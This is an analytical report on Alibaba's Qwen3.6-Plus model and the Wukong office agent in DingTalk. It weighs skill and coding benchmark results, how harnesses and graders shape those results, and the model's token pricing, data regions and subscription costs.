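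The best evidence on the value of skills comes from outside Alibaba. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 published skills. They ran 19 combinations of agent and model on each task, with and without the relevant skill. Another model gave each result two scores out of 100, one for reaching the goal and one for following the skill's instructions, which were combined into an overall score.

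| Model | Overall score without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 | 92.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.7 | 91.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 57.4 | 70.8 |

Skills raised overall scores by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Most of the gain came from models following instructions better, because most models could already reach the goal. This matters in an office, where a report with the right figures may still be useless if it does not follow the company's format.

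The results give Chen Hang's thesis some support. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, scored higher with a skill than Claude Opus 4.8 did without one, and when both had the skill, the gap shrank from 5.9 points to 1.6. But Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, gained only 7.1 points. Written knowledge of a job helps much less if the model does not follow it closely. The one Qwen model in the study gained 13.4 points but still scored well below Opus 4.8. The study did not test Qwen3.6-Plus.

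For productivity and communication skills, the group closest to Wukong's work, the average score for following instructions rose from 20.0 to 52.5, but agents still lost almost half the points.

The gains in Wukong could well have been smaller than those Shaposhnikov and colleagues found. They told each agent that the relevant skill was installed, whereas an office agent has to choose one from many. They also graded the agents on instructions taken from the skill itself, which favours agents that have read it. They left out skills that need a database, an MCP connection or an outside service already filled with data, which excludes many skills for operating software like DingTalk. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs the skill registry they used, so they have an interest in showing that skills matter.

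### Ten packages for one-person teams

Alibaba's packages for one-person teams combined skills, workflows and industry data. The ten packages covered online retail, cross-border online retail, shops, manufacturing, legal services, recruitment, finance and accounting, design, software development and content creation. Chen Hang also imagined larger companies made up of many one-person teams. In such a company, a software engineer would also collect the requirements, design the product and follow up with customers.

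Alibaba said Wukong's package for cross-border retail could cut a week of a seller's work to an afternoon. This work normally involves studying Amazon's bestseller lists, comparing prices on Alibaba's wholesale site 1688, checking stock and delivery with suppliers, rewriting product titles and making videos in several languages. Chen Hang also described a shop that gained 100 customers with Wukong's help and spent 5,000 yuan on tokens in a month, or 50 yuan per customer. Whether that was a good price depends on how much each customer spent and how many would have come without Wukong.

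The AI Programming Lab reviewer tried four jobs suited to a one-person business: a web page, a 20-page comparison of coding tools, a plan to gain 10,000 followers in six months, and brand designs. The reviewer was pleased with the results but did not check whether the page attracted readers or the plan worked. None of the four jobs depended much on DingTalk, so they are better evidence for Wukong as a general agent than for the command-line rebuild.

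### What Qwen3.6-Plus was to do in Wukong

Two of the three uses named in the DingTalk announcement of 2 April were also for people working alone:

- **Software:** A user describes a program in ordinary language, and Wukong plans it, writes the code, generates a website and tests it.
- **Legal documents:** Wukong extracts important information from several documents, compares changes to clauses, points out risks and recommends a decision.
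- **Finance and manufacturing processes:** An employee states a goal, and Wukong looks up data, fills in forms and handles approvals across several systems.

Some of these uses depend on the platform much more than others. A developer can build a website with Qwen3.6-Plus in any good coding harness. A lawyer might benefit from the long context window, but also needs the right version of each contract, which DingTalk could help find if the firm stored its documents there. Finance and manufacturing fit the DingTalk team's case best, because an agent has to use several systems and know the company's rules. This work is also the hardest of the three, since many factories keep stock and production records in software from other companies.

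### Links beyond DingTalk

Outside DingTalk, Wukong could not rely on DingTalk's commands, so it had to operate screens made for people, with the weaknesses that the rebuild was supposed to remove. In the test on watermelonwater.tech, it opened a browser, searched Xiaohongshu for popular skincare products and put the results in a DingTalk table. It also published a post by filling in the site's page. Feishu's agent, Aily, failed at the search, often getting stuck at the login screen. Chen Hang named closed platforms that block agents as one of his two main worries, along with a shortage of computing power.

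The plan to turn Alibaba's own services into skills could have solved part of this problem. At the launch, Alibaba promised to add 1688, Alibaba Cloud and the shopping site Tmall over time, besides Taobao and Alipay, and to connect Wukong to Slack, Microsoft Teams and WeChat. Chen Hang spoke as if the messaging links already existed, saying Wukong "can connect to all of them". According to the Huxiu article, he personally pressed the heads of several Alibaba businesses to connect their services.

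The DingTalk connection, the marketplace and the ten packages launched in March, at first only for invited testers. There is no clear sign that the promised links to Alibaba's shopping and payment services, or to Slack and Teams, went live in Wukong before August. Some similar links appeared in other Alibaba products. By July, QoderWork worked with DingTalk, WeChat and Feishu, according to 杨 (2026), *报道称阿里拟整合 QoderWork、悟空、MuleRun 三大 Agent 产品*.

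QwenWork replaced Wukong on 3 August. Its initial connection to DingTalk let it draw on messages, documents, approvals and company knowledge bases, according to 叶 (2026) in *阿里旗下三大Agent产品全面整合，“千问办公”开启公测 AI办公智能体入口之争打响*. For 1688, Alibaba used Accio, a separate agent for merchants. On 13 October it opened Accio to the site's more than 100 million annual buyers and over a million manufacturers, according to 紫牛新闻's *1688全面接入Accio，超1亿买家、百万源头工厂正在涌入* (2026). Accio could find suppliers, compare their prices and help run shops on Taobao and Tmall, which was much of what Alibaba had promised online sellers with Wukong.

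## Do the coding results show software ready for production?

Qwen3.6-Plus came close to Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's best models, on most of the coding tests that Alibaba reported in April 2026. The results are good evidence that it could repair existing programs, but weaker evidence that it could turn a prototype into software a company can depend on, because the work in these tests ends once a grader has checked the result.

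### The scores at launch

ToolHalla's *Qwen 3.6 Plus Review* (2026) gives the scores from a chart that a Qwen researcher posted on X at the end of March, during a free preview of the model. The Opus 4.5 scores also appear in the Qwen team's description of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, which a user copied to Hugging Face.

| Test | The model's job | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
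| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in an open-source program | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make longer, more realistic changes to a program | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix problems in several programming languages | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Finish a job by typing commands | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole repository from a written description | 37.9 | 43.2 |
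| Claw-Eval | Use several tools to do everyday work, such as scheduling | 58.7 | 59.6 |

ToolHalla attributes the Opus scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and NL2Repo to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, apparently by mistake. Two other sources support the Terminal-Bench figure. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* reports that the Qwen team's next model scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on this test. *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Challenges GPT-5.4 on Agentic Coding* (Rowe, 2026) gives the next model's score as 65.4, which implies 61.6 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

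OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and remove the unfair ones. A model solves a problem only if every test passes after its change to the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so Opus 4.5's lead of 2.1 points is about ten problems, and another set of 500 could easily have reversed it.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Qwen3.6-Plus matched Opus 4.5 in programming, which is a fair description of most results in the table. But Qwen3.6-Plus was furthest behind on NL2Repo, the test most like building a finished product, and both models scored lowest there.

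### What the test conditions changed

The Qwen team ran the SWE-bench tests in its own simple harness. This was its least worrying choice, since many developers use something similar, but the team could adjust the harness to suit its own models. The team also did not make clear in the launch post whether Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified came from the same harness.

For SWE-bench Pro, the team corrected some faulty tasks and ran all the models on the corrected version. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, supports this decision, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated pipeline identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task description never mentioned. Others checked too little, so an incomplete feature could pass, and the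 engineers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

The corrections probably make the comparison with Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro fairer. But the Qwen team did not list the tasks it changed, so outsiders cannot check the corrections or reliably compare 56.6 with scores from the original version.

The Qwen team made two of the other tests in the launch post, but neither affects the six scores above. QwenWebBench covers web pages and other visual code, with an AI model as the judge, and QwenClawBench covers the kind of jobs people give to agents such as OpenClaw. A company's own test can favour its models even without cheating, because the same people choose what to train for and what to measure. The small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trailed Opus 4.5 by 9.6 points on Claw-Eval but led it by 0.3 points on QwenClawBench. However, Opus 4.5 beat both small Qwen3.6 models on QwenWebBench. The team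 has since published QwenClawBench, so others can run it.

The choice of rival model made a bigger difference. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days*. The change matters little on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, or on SWE-bench Pro, where CodingFleet, a service for trying AI models, gives it a score of 57.3. But Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which would have put Qwen3.6-Plus 3.8 points behind on the only test in the table where it led.

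These scores are now old. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, reached 60.6 on SWE-bench Pro in May 2026, and FlowHunt, which sells tools for building AI workflows, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth or seventh, depending on how one counts, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability soon after its release. FlowHunt now ranks it 30th of 45. Qwen3.6-Plus is older and weaker than Qwen3.7-Max, so it is not among the leading models now.

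### Three successes out of three

Claw-Eval is the closest of the published tests to the work Wukong was built for. The version that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, describe has 300 tasks, from simple scheduling to jobs that involve several systems and financial rules. Graders check a record of what the agent did as well as the files it produced. They score each attempt with this formula:

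score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

The weights α and β add up to 1. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers when its tools fail. Since safety multiplies everything else, an agent that breaks a rule cannot make up for it by finishing the job. An attempt passes if it scores above 0.75, so an agent can pass with part of the job undone.

The researchers run each task three times. Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt passes, and pass^3 is the share on which all three do. Pass^3 is more relevant to office work, because an employee who has to check which of three expense reports is correct saves little time.

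The 58.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus is a pass^3 score, the percentage of tasks a model completes in all three attempts. The team's description of Qwen3.6-27B gives two Claw-Eval results for Opus 4.5, an average of 76.6 and a pass^3 of 59.6, and the launch chart used the pass^3 score. The team probably ran an earlier version of the test with 104 tasks, because all its published pass^3 scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 104. If so, Qwen3.6-Plus passed 61 tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 62, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed 63, which suggests that differences this small mean very little.

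To see what 58.7% could mean for a single attempt, suppose every attempt at every task has the same independent chance of success, p. Then:

p³ = 0.587, so p ≈ 0.84

The chance of completing five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would be:

0.84⁵ ≈ 0.41 (using the unrounded value of p)

An agent that succeeds at 84% of jobs would therefore complete five without a failure only about 40% of the time.

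Real tasks don't all have the same chance of success. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-Plus's open predecessor, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but not Qwen3.6-Plus itself. The older model passed 56.8% of tasks on all three attempts and 71.9% at least once, so it failed 28.1% every time and had mixed results on the other 15.1%. If every task had the same chance of success, passing 56.8% of them three times running would imply an 83% chance per attempt, and the model would have failed all three attempts on only about one task in 200.

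Each of the mixed tasks passed once or twice in three attempts, so the model's average success rate was between 62% and 67%. It would complete five randomly chosen tasks in a row only 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 39% under the equal-chance formula. But a company that used the agent only for jobs it had always done correctly could do far better than 39%. For that company, finding out which jobs the agent does reliably would help more than a slightly better model.

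Steps within one job are not independent either. If an agent opens the wrong budget sheet, every later entry goes into it. The main results also come from tests in which the tools always worked. When Ye and colleagues made tools fail on purpose, pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points.

### Measurements after the launch

No independent run of these tests on Qwen3.6-Plus appears to exist. The closest substitute is a trial that ToolHalla reported, run by Qubrid, a company that hosts the model. Qwen3.6-Plus took an average of 13.9 seconds to respond, compared with 39.1 for Qwen3.5-Plus, and none of Qubrid's tests gave inconsistent results, compared with two for the older model. These results fit Alibaba's description of the model as stable, but ToolHalla did not report how many tests Qubrid ran or how difficult they were.

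Outsiders have tested two models related to Qwen3.6-Plus. FlowHunt lists an independent SWE-bench Verified score of 68.8% for Qwen3.7-Max, while Alibaba reported 80.4%. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B solved 44 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the Qwen team reported 53.5%. The paper used a simple public harness, mini-swe-agent, and does not mention correcting any tasks, which could explain much of the difference.

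Qwen3.6-Plus might well lose about ten points under the same conditions. A rival model moved to an unfamiliar harness could lose just as much, so the drop would not show that Alibaba had exaggerated its position against Claude. But it would matter to a customer who expected the 78.8 score to hold in their own setup.

Qwen3.6-Plus's most discouraging results on long jobs come from Alibaba itself. In May, the Qwen team asked several models to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on an AI chip. Qwen3.7-Max, which had not encountered the chip in training, worked for about 35 hours and made the kernel 10 times as fast. GLM 5.1 reached 7.3 times, Kimi K2.6 reached 5.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 3.3. Qwen3.6-Plus reached only 1.1. The team ended a session if the model issued no tool commands for five rounds in a row, as some models did once they found no way to make further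 progress.

Alibaba was promoting Qwen3.7-Max at the time, so it had a reason to pick a task that made the older model look bad. Few companies need faster kernels, either. But the task should have suited the capability loop, since a program timed every attempt and gave the model the result. Qwen3.6-Plus did much better in another of the team's tests, a simulated year of running a start-up. It earned $1.05 million, about three times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus and half as much as Qwen3.7-Max.

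### The same model in a different harness

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured how much the harness alone can change a result, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the small open relative of Qwen3.6-Plus. In the control runs, the harness kept the entire record of the job in the model's context window and stopped when the window was full. In the other runs, it shortened old tool results as the window filled, intervened when the model kept repeating a failed command, and handled a few predictable command errors.

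With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the control runs and 72 with the changes. On 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with a window of 49,152 tokens, the number solved rose from 31 to 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions scored nearly the same on both tests. Lewis developed the changes partly on tasks from the same test families, so the gains on unfamiliar work may be smaller.

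Ordinary bug fixes would rarely fill the far larger context window of Qwen3.6-Plus, so the harness would matter more in long jobs. A score from the Qwen team's harness is therefore a reasonable guide to short repairs in another good harness, but a poor guide to long jobs in Wukong. Alibaba does not seem to have described how Wukong handles a full window.

Alibaba trained Qwen3.7-Max on many combinations of tasks, harnesses and graders so that the model would not learn tricks that work in only one setup. The company has not said whether it trained Qwen3.6-Plus the same way.

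### What passing the tests leaves out

Two agents can submit equally successful fixes after working in very different ways. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They labelled each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, then compared each run with other successful runs on the same task and scored how orderly the work was.

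They classed 229 runs as ideal, 785 as solid and 122, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent might retry blindly, break something it had already fixed or never check its work. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across the eight models, none of which was a Qwen model.

The word "lucky" is a little harsh, because it describes how the agent worked, and the code it produced may still be good. The share of lucky passes also depends on the score cutoff the researchers chose. How the agent reached a bug fix hardly matters if a developer will review it. The process matters more when an agent works on live systems, because sending a customs declaration five times can cause harm, unlike rerunning a test.

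An agent can also work methodically from a false premise. Wang and colleagues looked for false claims in the written reasoning of four open models, two of them from Qwen, on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reasoning in an average run contained 191 checkable claims about the task, and at least 9.6% of them were false. The error rate was 5.5% for claims about the requirements and 13.5% for claims about the original code. One false claim was that the code already handled every email field in a list, when it handled only the first two.

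Most false claims did no harm, and 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one. But the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to false claims. When they replayed these runs and corrected a false claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. Most of the tasks still failed, often because the patch had other defects. The fixes support part of the Qwen team's argument, since they show that a model that receives the right fact can usually use it. But some false claims left defects that the tests did not catch, so the agent had no error message to respond to.

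METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, whether they would accept code that had passed. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI results by that figure to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

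Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic tests did.

If the same gap applied to Qwen3.6-Plus, its score of 78.8% would fall to about 55%. This is only a rough guide, because METR tested four Claude models and GPT-5, all from 2024 and 2025, and the gap varied between them. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, as human developers normally can. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But the tasks were small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, while finishing a prototype can take thousands.

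Real projects accept a lot of code from AI agents. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined changes to build scripts, which assemble a program from its source files. Developers accepted 238 of 387 changes by agents, usually without edits and right after the automatic checks passed. This is good evidence that agents save developers work, but quick acceptance can also mean that nobody looked closely, and some changes added new problems to the scripts. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covered 8,106 fixes proposed by five coding agents. Projects accepted many of them but closed or left open a substantial share, often because tests failed or the fix was incomplete.

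Maintainers sometimes reject AI-written code for reasons other than its quality. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), some refuse it on principle or close a proposal just because it looks AI-written. Most of the rejected proposals in that study received no comment or review. METR's maintainers did not know which changes came from AI, so bias against AI is less likely to explain its result.

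### Two very large rewrites

The best evidence for AI-written production software comes from two projects far larger than anything in these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines.

Later in the year, Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

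These projects are strong evidence that AI agents can produce more than demonstrations. Claude moved the Bun code at nearly 49,000 lines a day, and no engineer could have read it all at that pace, so the project must have relied heavily on automatic checks. Bun already had a large set of tests, written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript, that work whatever language Bun is written in.

In a rewrite, the agent can also find errors by comparing the new version's behavior with the old one's. A prototype has no old version to compare against, and much of its intended behavior is still undecided, such as who may cancel the chief executive's meeting. The engineers were experts in the software they were replacing, while Alibaba suggested that Wukong users could describe a program in ordinary language and have it built. Sumner used Claude, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which could barely improve one kernel in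 Alibaba's own trial, might not have matched the result.

### How to test the claim directly

To test Alibaba's claim fairly, researchers could collect 100 prototypes from companies, each with a written list of what the finished software must do. Qwen3.5-Plus, Opus 4.5 and the date-stamped version of Qwen3.6-Plus would each try to finish every prototype three times, in the same harness. Human developers would finish the same prototypes without AI.

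Engineers who did not know where the code came from would then review each version and record how many hours of work it still needed. The companies would run the approved versions for three months and count the failures, security faults and repairs. Alibaba would be right if most of the Qwen versions went into use after a few hours of human work and failed no more often than the developers' versions.

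With 100 prototypes, a 60% success rate would have a margin of error of about ten points in either direction. That is precise enough to show whether Qwen3.6-Plus usually produces finished software, but not to distinguish it from a model that scores two points higher.

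## What the model cost, and whether a company needed Wukong to use it

A company could use Qwen3.6-Plus without Wukong by calling it through Model Studio, from its own software or from a coding tool its developers already used. A 40-step job cost a few yuan this way. Wukong members paid for a ready-made harness with access to DingTalk, which a company would otherwise have had to put together itself.

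| Route | Who it suited | What the user had to build | Company data it could reach | Price in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | Office staff in companies that used DingTalk | Nothing | DingTalk data and files on the user's computer | Limited free use, then 39 or 99 yuan a month |
| Model Studio | Companies with programmers | A harness, tools and a screen for users | Whatever the company's software sent | From 2 yuan per million input tokens |
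| Coding tools connected to Model Studio | Developers | Nothing beyond a few settings | Code and other files on the developer's computer | The same token prices, or a subscription |
| Qwen Chat | People trying out the model | Nothing | Only what they typed or uploaded | Free |

Wukong had the widest access to workplace data. According to DingTalk's *Wukong FAQ*, it could use chats, contacts, documents, mail, approvals, calendars, attendance records and video meetings with the user's permission. But a developer could get much of the same data without Wukong by connecting Claude Code or OpenClaw to Qwen3.6-Plus and adding dws, DingTalk's command-line tool.

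### How a coding tool switches models

A coding tool sends each request to a model service in a fixed format. In OpenAI's format, a request contains the model's name, the messages so far and descriptions of the available tools. Anthropic's format carries much the same information under different labels, such as "tool_use" for the model's command and "tool_result" for the harness's reply. (Anthropic charges for the tokens in both.)

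Because Model Studio accepts both formats, the developer only has to change three settings:

- **Address:** the Alibaba Cloud server that will receive the requests.
- **Key:** a secret code that identifies the customer, so that Alibaba Cloud knows whom to bill.
- **Model name:** `qwen3.6-plus`.

Claude Code has separate settings for its main model and for a smaller, faster one that does minor jobs. In its launch post, the Qwen team set both to Qwen3.6-Plus. OpenClaw users put the same details in a settings file. The team also listed Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, as compatible.

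Qwen Code, Alibaba's own coding agent for the command line, was easier still. Each user only had to sign in to get 1,000 free calls a day, enough for 25 jobs of 40 calls. But Alibaba had started charging for Qwen Code by the time it released Qwen3.7-Max in May, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

The preserve_thinking setting is Alibaba's own addition to the shared format, so a developer can use it only if the coding tool can send extra settings.

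Developers could also pay by subscription. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* from April compares two plans. The Coding Plan, for individuals, limited the number of model calls every five hours and every week. A 40-step job used 40 calls whether each contained 2,000 tokens or 200,000, so the plan suited jobs with few steps and a lot of text. The Token Plan Team Edition deducted credits according to tokens and had no five-hour or weekly quotas. Alibaba Cloud offered it only in Singapore and promised not to train models on customers' conversations.

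### Where the model processed the data

Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the model covers six regions: Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong. The region determines where a request enters Alibaba's network, but the model may run elsewhere.

Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 1 April states that the Singapore region stored data in Singapore and ran the model on computers anywhere outside mainland China. The other regions outside mainland China offered Qwen3.6-Plus only under a "Global" arrangement. In February, Alibaba Cloud said this meant that models ran worldwide and that data was stored in Virginia for customers who connected there. It did not say that mainland China was excluded. A company that had to keep its data out of mainland China would therefore have been safer with Singapore, at nearly twice the price.

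Connecting to Frankfurt did not keep the processing in Europe, though a German company could easily assume it did. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists an EU-only arrangement for an older model, qwen-plus, but none for Qwen3.6-Plus.

### The full price list

These are the standard prices in yuan per million tokens. They come from price lists still in use in November 2026 and leave out temporary discounts.

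| | Beijing, requests up to 256,000 tokens | Beijing, longer requests | Singapore, up to 256,000 tokens | Singapore, longer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 8 | 3.747 | 14.988 |
| Output, including reasoning | 12 | 48 | 22.483 | 44.965 |
| Saving text in the cache | 2.5 | 10 | 4.684 | 18.736 |
| Reading text from the cache | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 1.499 |
| Batch input | 1 | 4 | Not offered | Not offered |
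| Batch output | 6 | 24 | Not offered | Not offered |

Input and output prices in Frankfurt, Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong are the same as in Beijing, but those regions have no batch service. Batch service is for work that can wait, such as sorting 10,000 customer reviews overnight. It suits agents badly because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last one.

In April, DingTalk advertised input "as low as RMB 2 per million tokens", which was the ordinary rate in Beijing for all but very long requests. But output cost six times as much.

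DingTalk also praised the model's "outstanding cost efficiency", although Qwen3.6-Plus was much more expensive than the model it replaced, Qwen3.5-Plus. In Beijing, the older model costs 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 for output in requests of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.6-Plus therefore had to finish a job with less than 40% of the tokens Qwen3.5-Plus used to be cheaper. It might still have been better value if it failed less often, since a failed job also wastes an employee's time.

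### What one job cost

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls. The first contains 21,000 input tokens, and the record grows by 2,000 tokens with each call: 1,000 that the model produces and 1,000 of tool results. The calls then average 60,000 input tokens. At Beijing prices:

Input: 40 × 60,000 = 2,400,000 tokens, or 4.80 yuan

Output: 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 tokens, or 0.48 yuan

Total: 5.28 yuan

Most of this money pays for the model to process the same text again and again. With caching, Model Studio keeps text it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price when the harness sends it again. Saving the text costs 25% more than normal input. If the cache works perfectly, the agent saves 99,000 tokens, the length of the final record, and reads the other 2,301,000 from the cache:

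Saving: 99,000 tokens × 2.5 yuan per million = 0.25 yuan

Reading: 2,301,000 tokens × 0.2 yuan per million = 0.46 yuan

Output: 0.48 yuan

Total: 1.19 yuan

Caching cut the cost by more than three quarters. But the dated version of the model did not support caching, so a company that wanted a fixed version had to pay the full 5.28 yuan.

Alibaba Cloud charges a higher rate for requests over 256,000 input tokens, and that rate applies to the whole request, not just the part above the limit. A request of 250,000 tokens costs 0.50 yuan, while one of 260,000 costs 2.08 yuan. If the 40 calls averaged 300,000 tokens and all passed the limit, the job would have five times as much input and, without caching, cost more than 18 times as much, at 97.92 yuan. With caching, it would cost 14.64 yuan.

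A harness can avoid this by deleting or summarising old results before the record reaches 256,000 tokens. The million-token window is worth its price mainly when the model has to process all the text at once, such as when comparing hundreds of contracts.

### The same job with Claude

In Singapore, Qwen3.6-Plus cost about $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its percentages for caching were the same as Alibaba's. *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Plus* (van Weelie, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the leading closed models at the time of the release, along with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

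| Model | The 40-call job without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus in Singapore | $1.32 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $13.00 | $2.77 |

Qwen3.6-Plus cost roughly a tenth as much as the other model. The ratio would vary because the two models split text into tokens differently and may need different numbers of steps.

With caching, a company would save about $247 on 100 such jobs by using Qwen3.6-Plus. Opus 4.6 scored two points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which would mean two more failures in those 100 jobs with Qwen3.6-Plus. Claude would be cheaper only if each of those failures cost the company over $120. Most failed bug fixes would cost less than that, but a wrong customs declaration might cost more. Many of DingTalk's customers couldn't choose Claude anyway, because Anthropic did not offer it in mainland China.

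### What Wukong charged

Wukong's free allowance was also open to users whose companies did not pay for DingTalk. In March, every user got 100 credits a day, up to 500 a month, according to DingTalk's *Pricing and Plans*. Companies could not yet buy Wukong for their staff. By May, users got 100 credits a day for seven days each month, according to DingTalk's *Packages and Pricing*.

Company membership followed in the spring. DingTalk's *Wukong Enterprise Membership FAQ* gives these terms for each employee:

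| | Ordinary member | Premium member |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | 39 yuan | 99 yuan |
| Monthly credits | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Price per credit | 0.039 yuan | 0.033 yuan |
| "Flagship" models | Yes | Yes |
| Connecting another model | No | Yes, with an administrator's approval |

Extra credits cost 0.049 yuan each. Members also skipped the invitation code that other users needed. Free users could not use the flagship models, but DingTalk did not say whether those included Qwen3.6-Plus. Its announcement offered the model to "subscribers", which suggests that people had to pay for it.

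Outside China, DingTalk charged $20 a month for 2,500 credits and $100 for 10,500. The $100 plan cost more per credit, and its main extra benefit was priority support.

DingTalk does not appear to have published how many tokens a credit covered, so customers could not compare Wukong's price directly with Model Studio's. DingTalk advised companies to record their use for a week or two and estimate from that. The 40-call job cost 1.19 yuan through Model Studio with caching, the price of about 30 credits on the ordinary plan. Wukong was cheaper if it used fewer than about 30 credits for the same job, provided the employee used all of the month's credits, since unused ones expired.

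Administrators could limit each employee's credits and Wukong's total use, and the lowest limit applied, according to DingTalk's *Wukong Enterprise Membership Grain Consumption* ("grain" literally translates DingTalk's word for a credit). A limit on company credits did not always stop the work, because Wukong automatically switched to the employee's personal credits when the company's ran out. These included any credits the employee had bought, so staff could pay for company work without noticing.

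### When Wukong was worth the money

For a small company, membership cost little compared with building a harness. Ordinary membership for 20 employees cost 780 yuan a month. If a developer cost 25,000 yuan a month and built something similar in only one month, the company would have spent about the price of 32 months' membership, before paying for tokens.

A company with 2,000 employees would have paid 78,000 yuan a month. Five developers working for six months would cost 750,000 yuan, which is less than ten months of fees. A large company could therefore benefit from building its own harness, especially if most employees used an agent only occasionally, because Model Studio charges nothing for people who don't use it. The company would still have to maintain the harness and pay for tokens.

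As a third option, Premium members could connect their own model to Wukong, and DingTalk charged no credits for using it. A company could have paid 99 yuan per person for the harness and bought Qwen3.6-Plus separately from Model Studio, where it could have seen exactly how many tokens each job took.

After QwenWork replaced Wukong, Alibaba began to include agent credits in DingTalk. In September it announced four paid DingTalk editions with QwenWork credits, and the new terms started to take effect on 21 October, according to DoNews. Companies on existing contracts kept their old terms.

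### Closed weights and cloud sales

Because Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus closed, customers could not run the model on their own computers to avoid its token charges. Van Weelie called it Alibaba's third closed commercial model and saw a shift towards making money through the cloud. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reached a similar conclusion, partly because Alibaba had also started charging for Qwen Code.

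Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell by 84% in the quarter that ended in March 2026, according to *阿里千问开始收费，比豆包便宜好几倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to minus 17.3 billion yuan, from 3.7 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the drop partly to attracting users to the Qwen App and building cloud infrastructure. In August it introduced paid plans for the app, at 19 to 128 yuan a month, while keeping a free version.

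A company that wanted to keep its documents on its own machines had a serious alternative in the smaller Qwen3.6 models. Alibaba released some of them openly, as it had promised, including Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and companies can run it with free software such as SGLang. Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as Qwen3.6-Plus on Claw-Eval, although it was probably weaker on harder programming.

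Running a model privately is cheaper only for heavy users. A suitable AI chip rented at $2 an hour costs about $1,440 a month, which would pay for 4,800 of the 40-call jobs on Qwen3.6-Plus in Singapore with caching. A company running 50 such jobs a day would spend about $450 a month through Model Studio.

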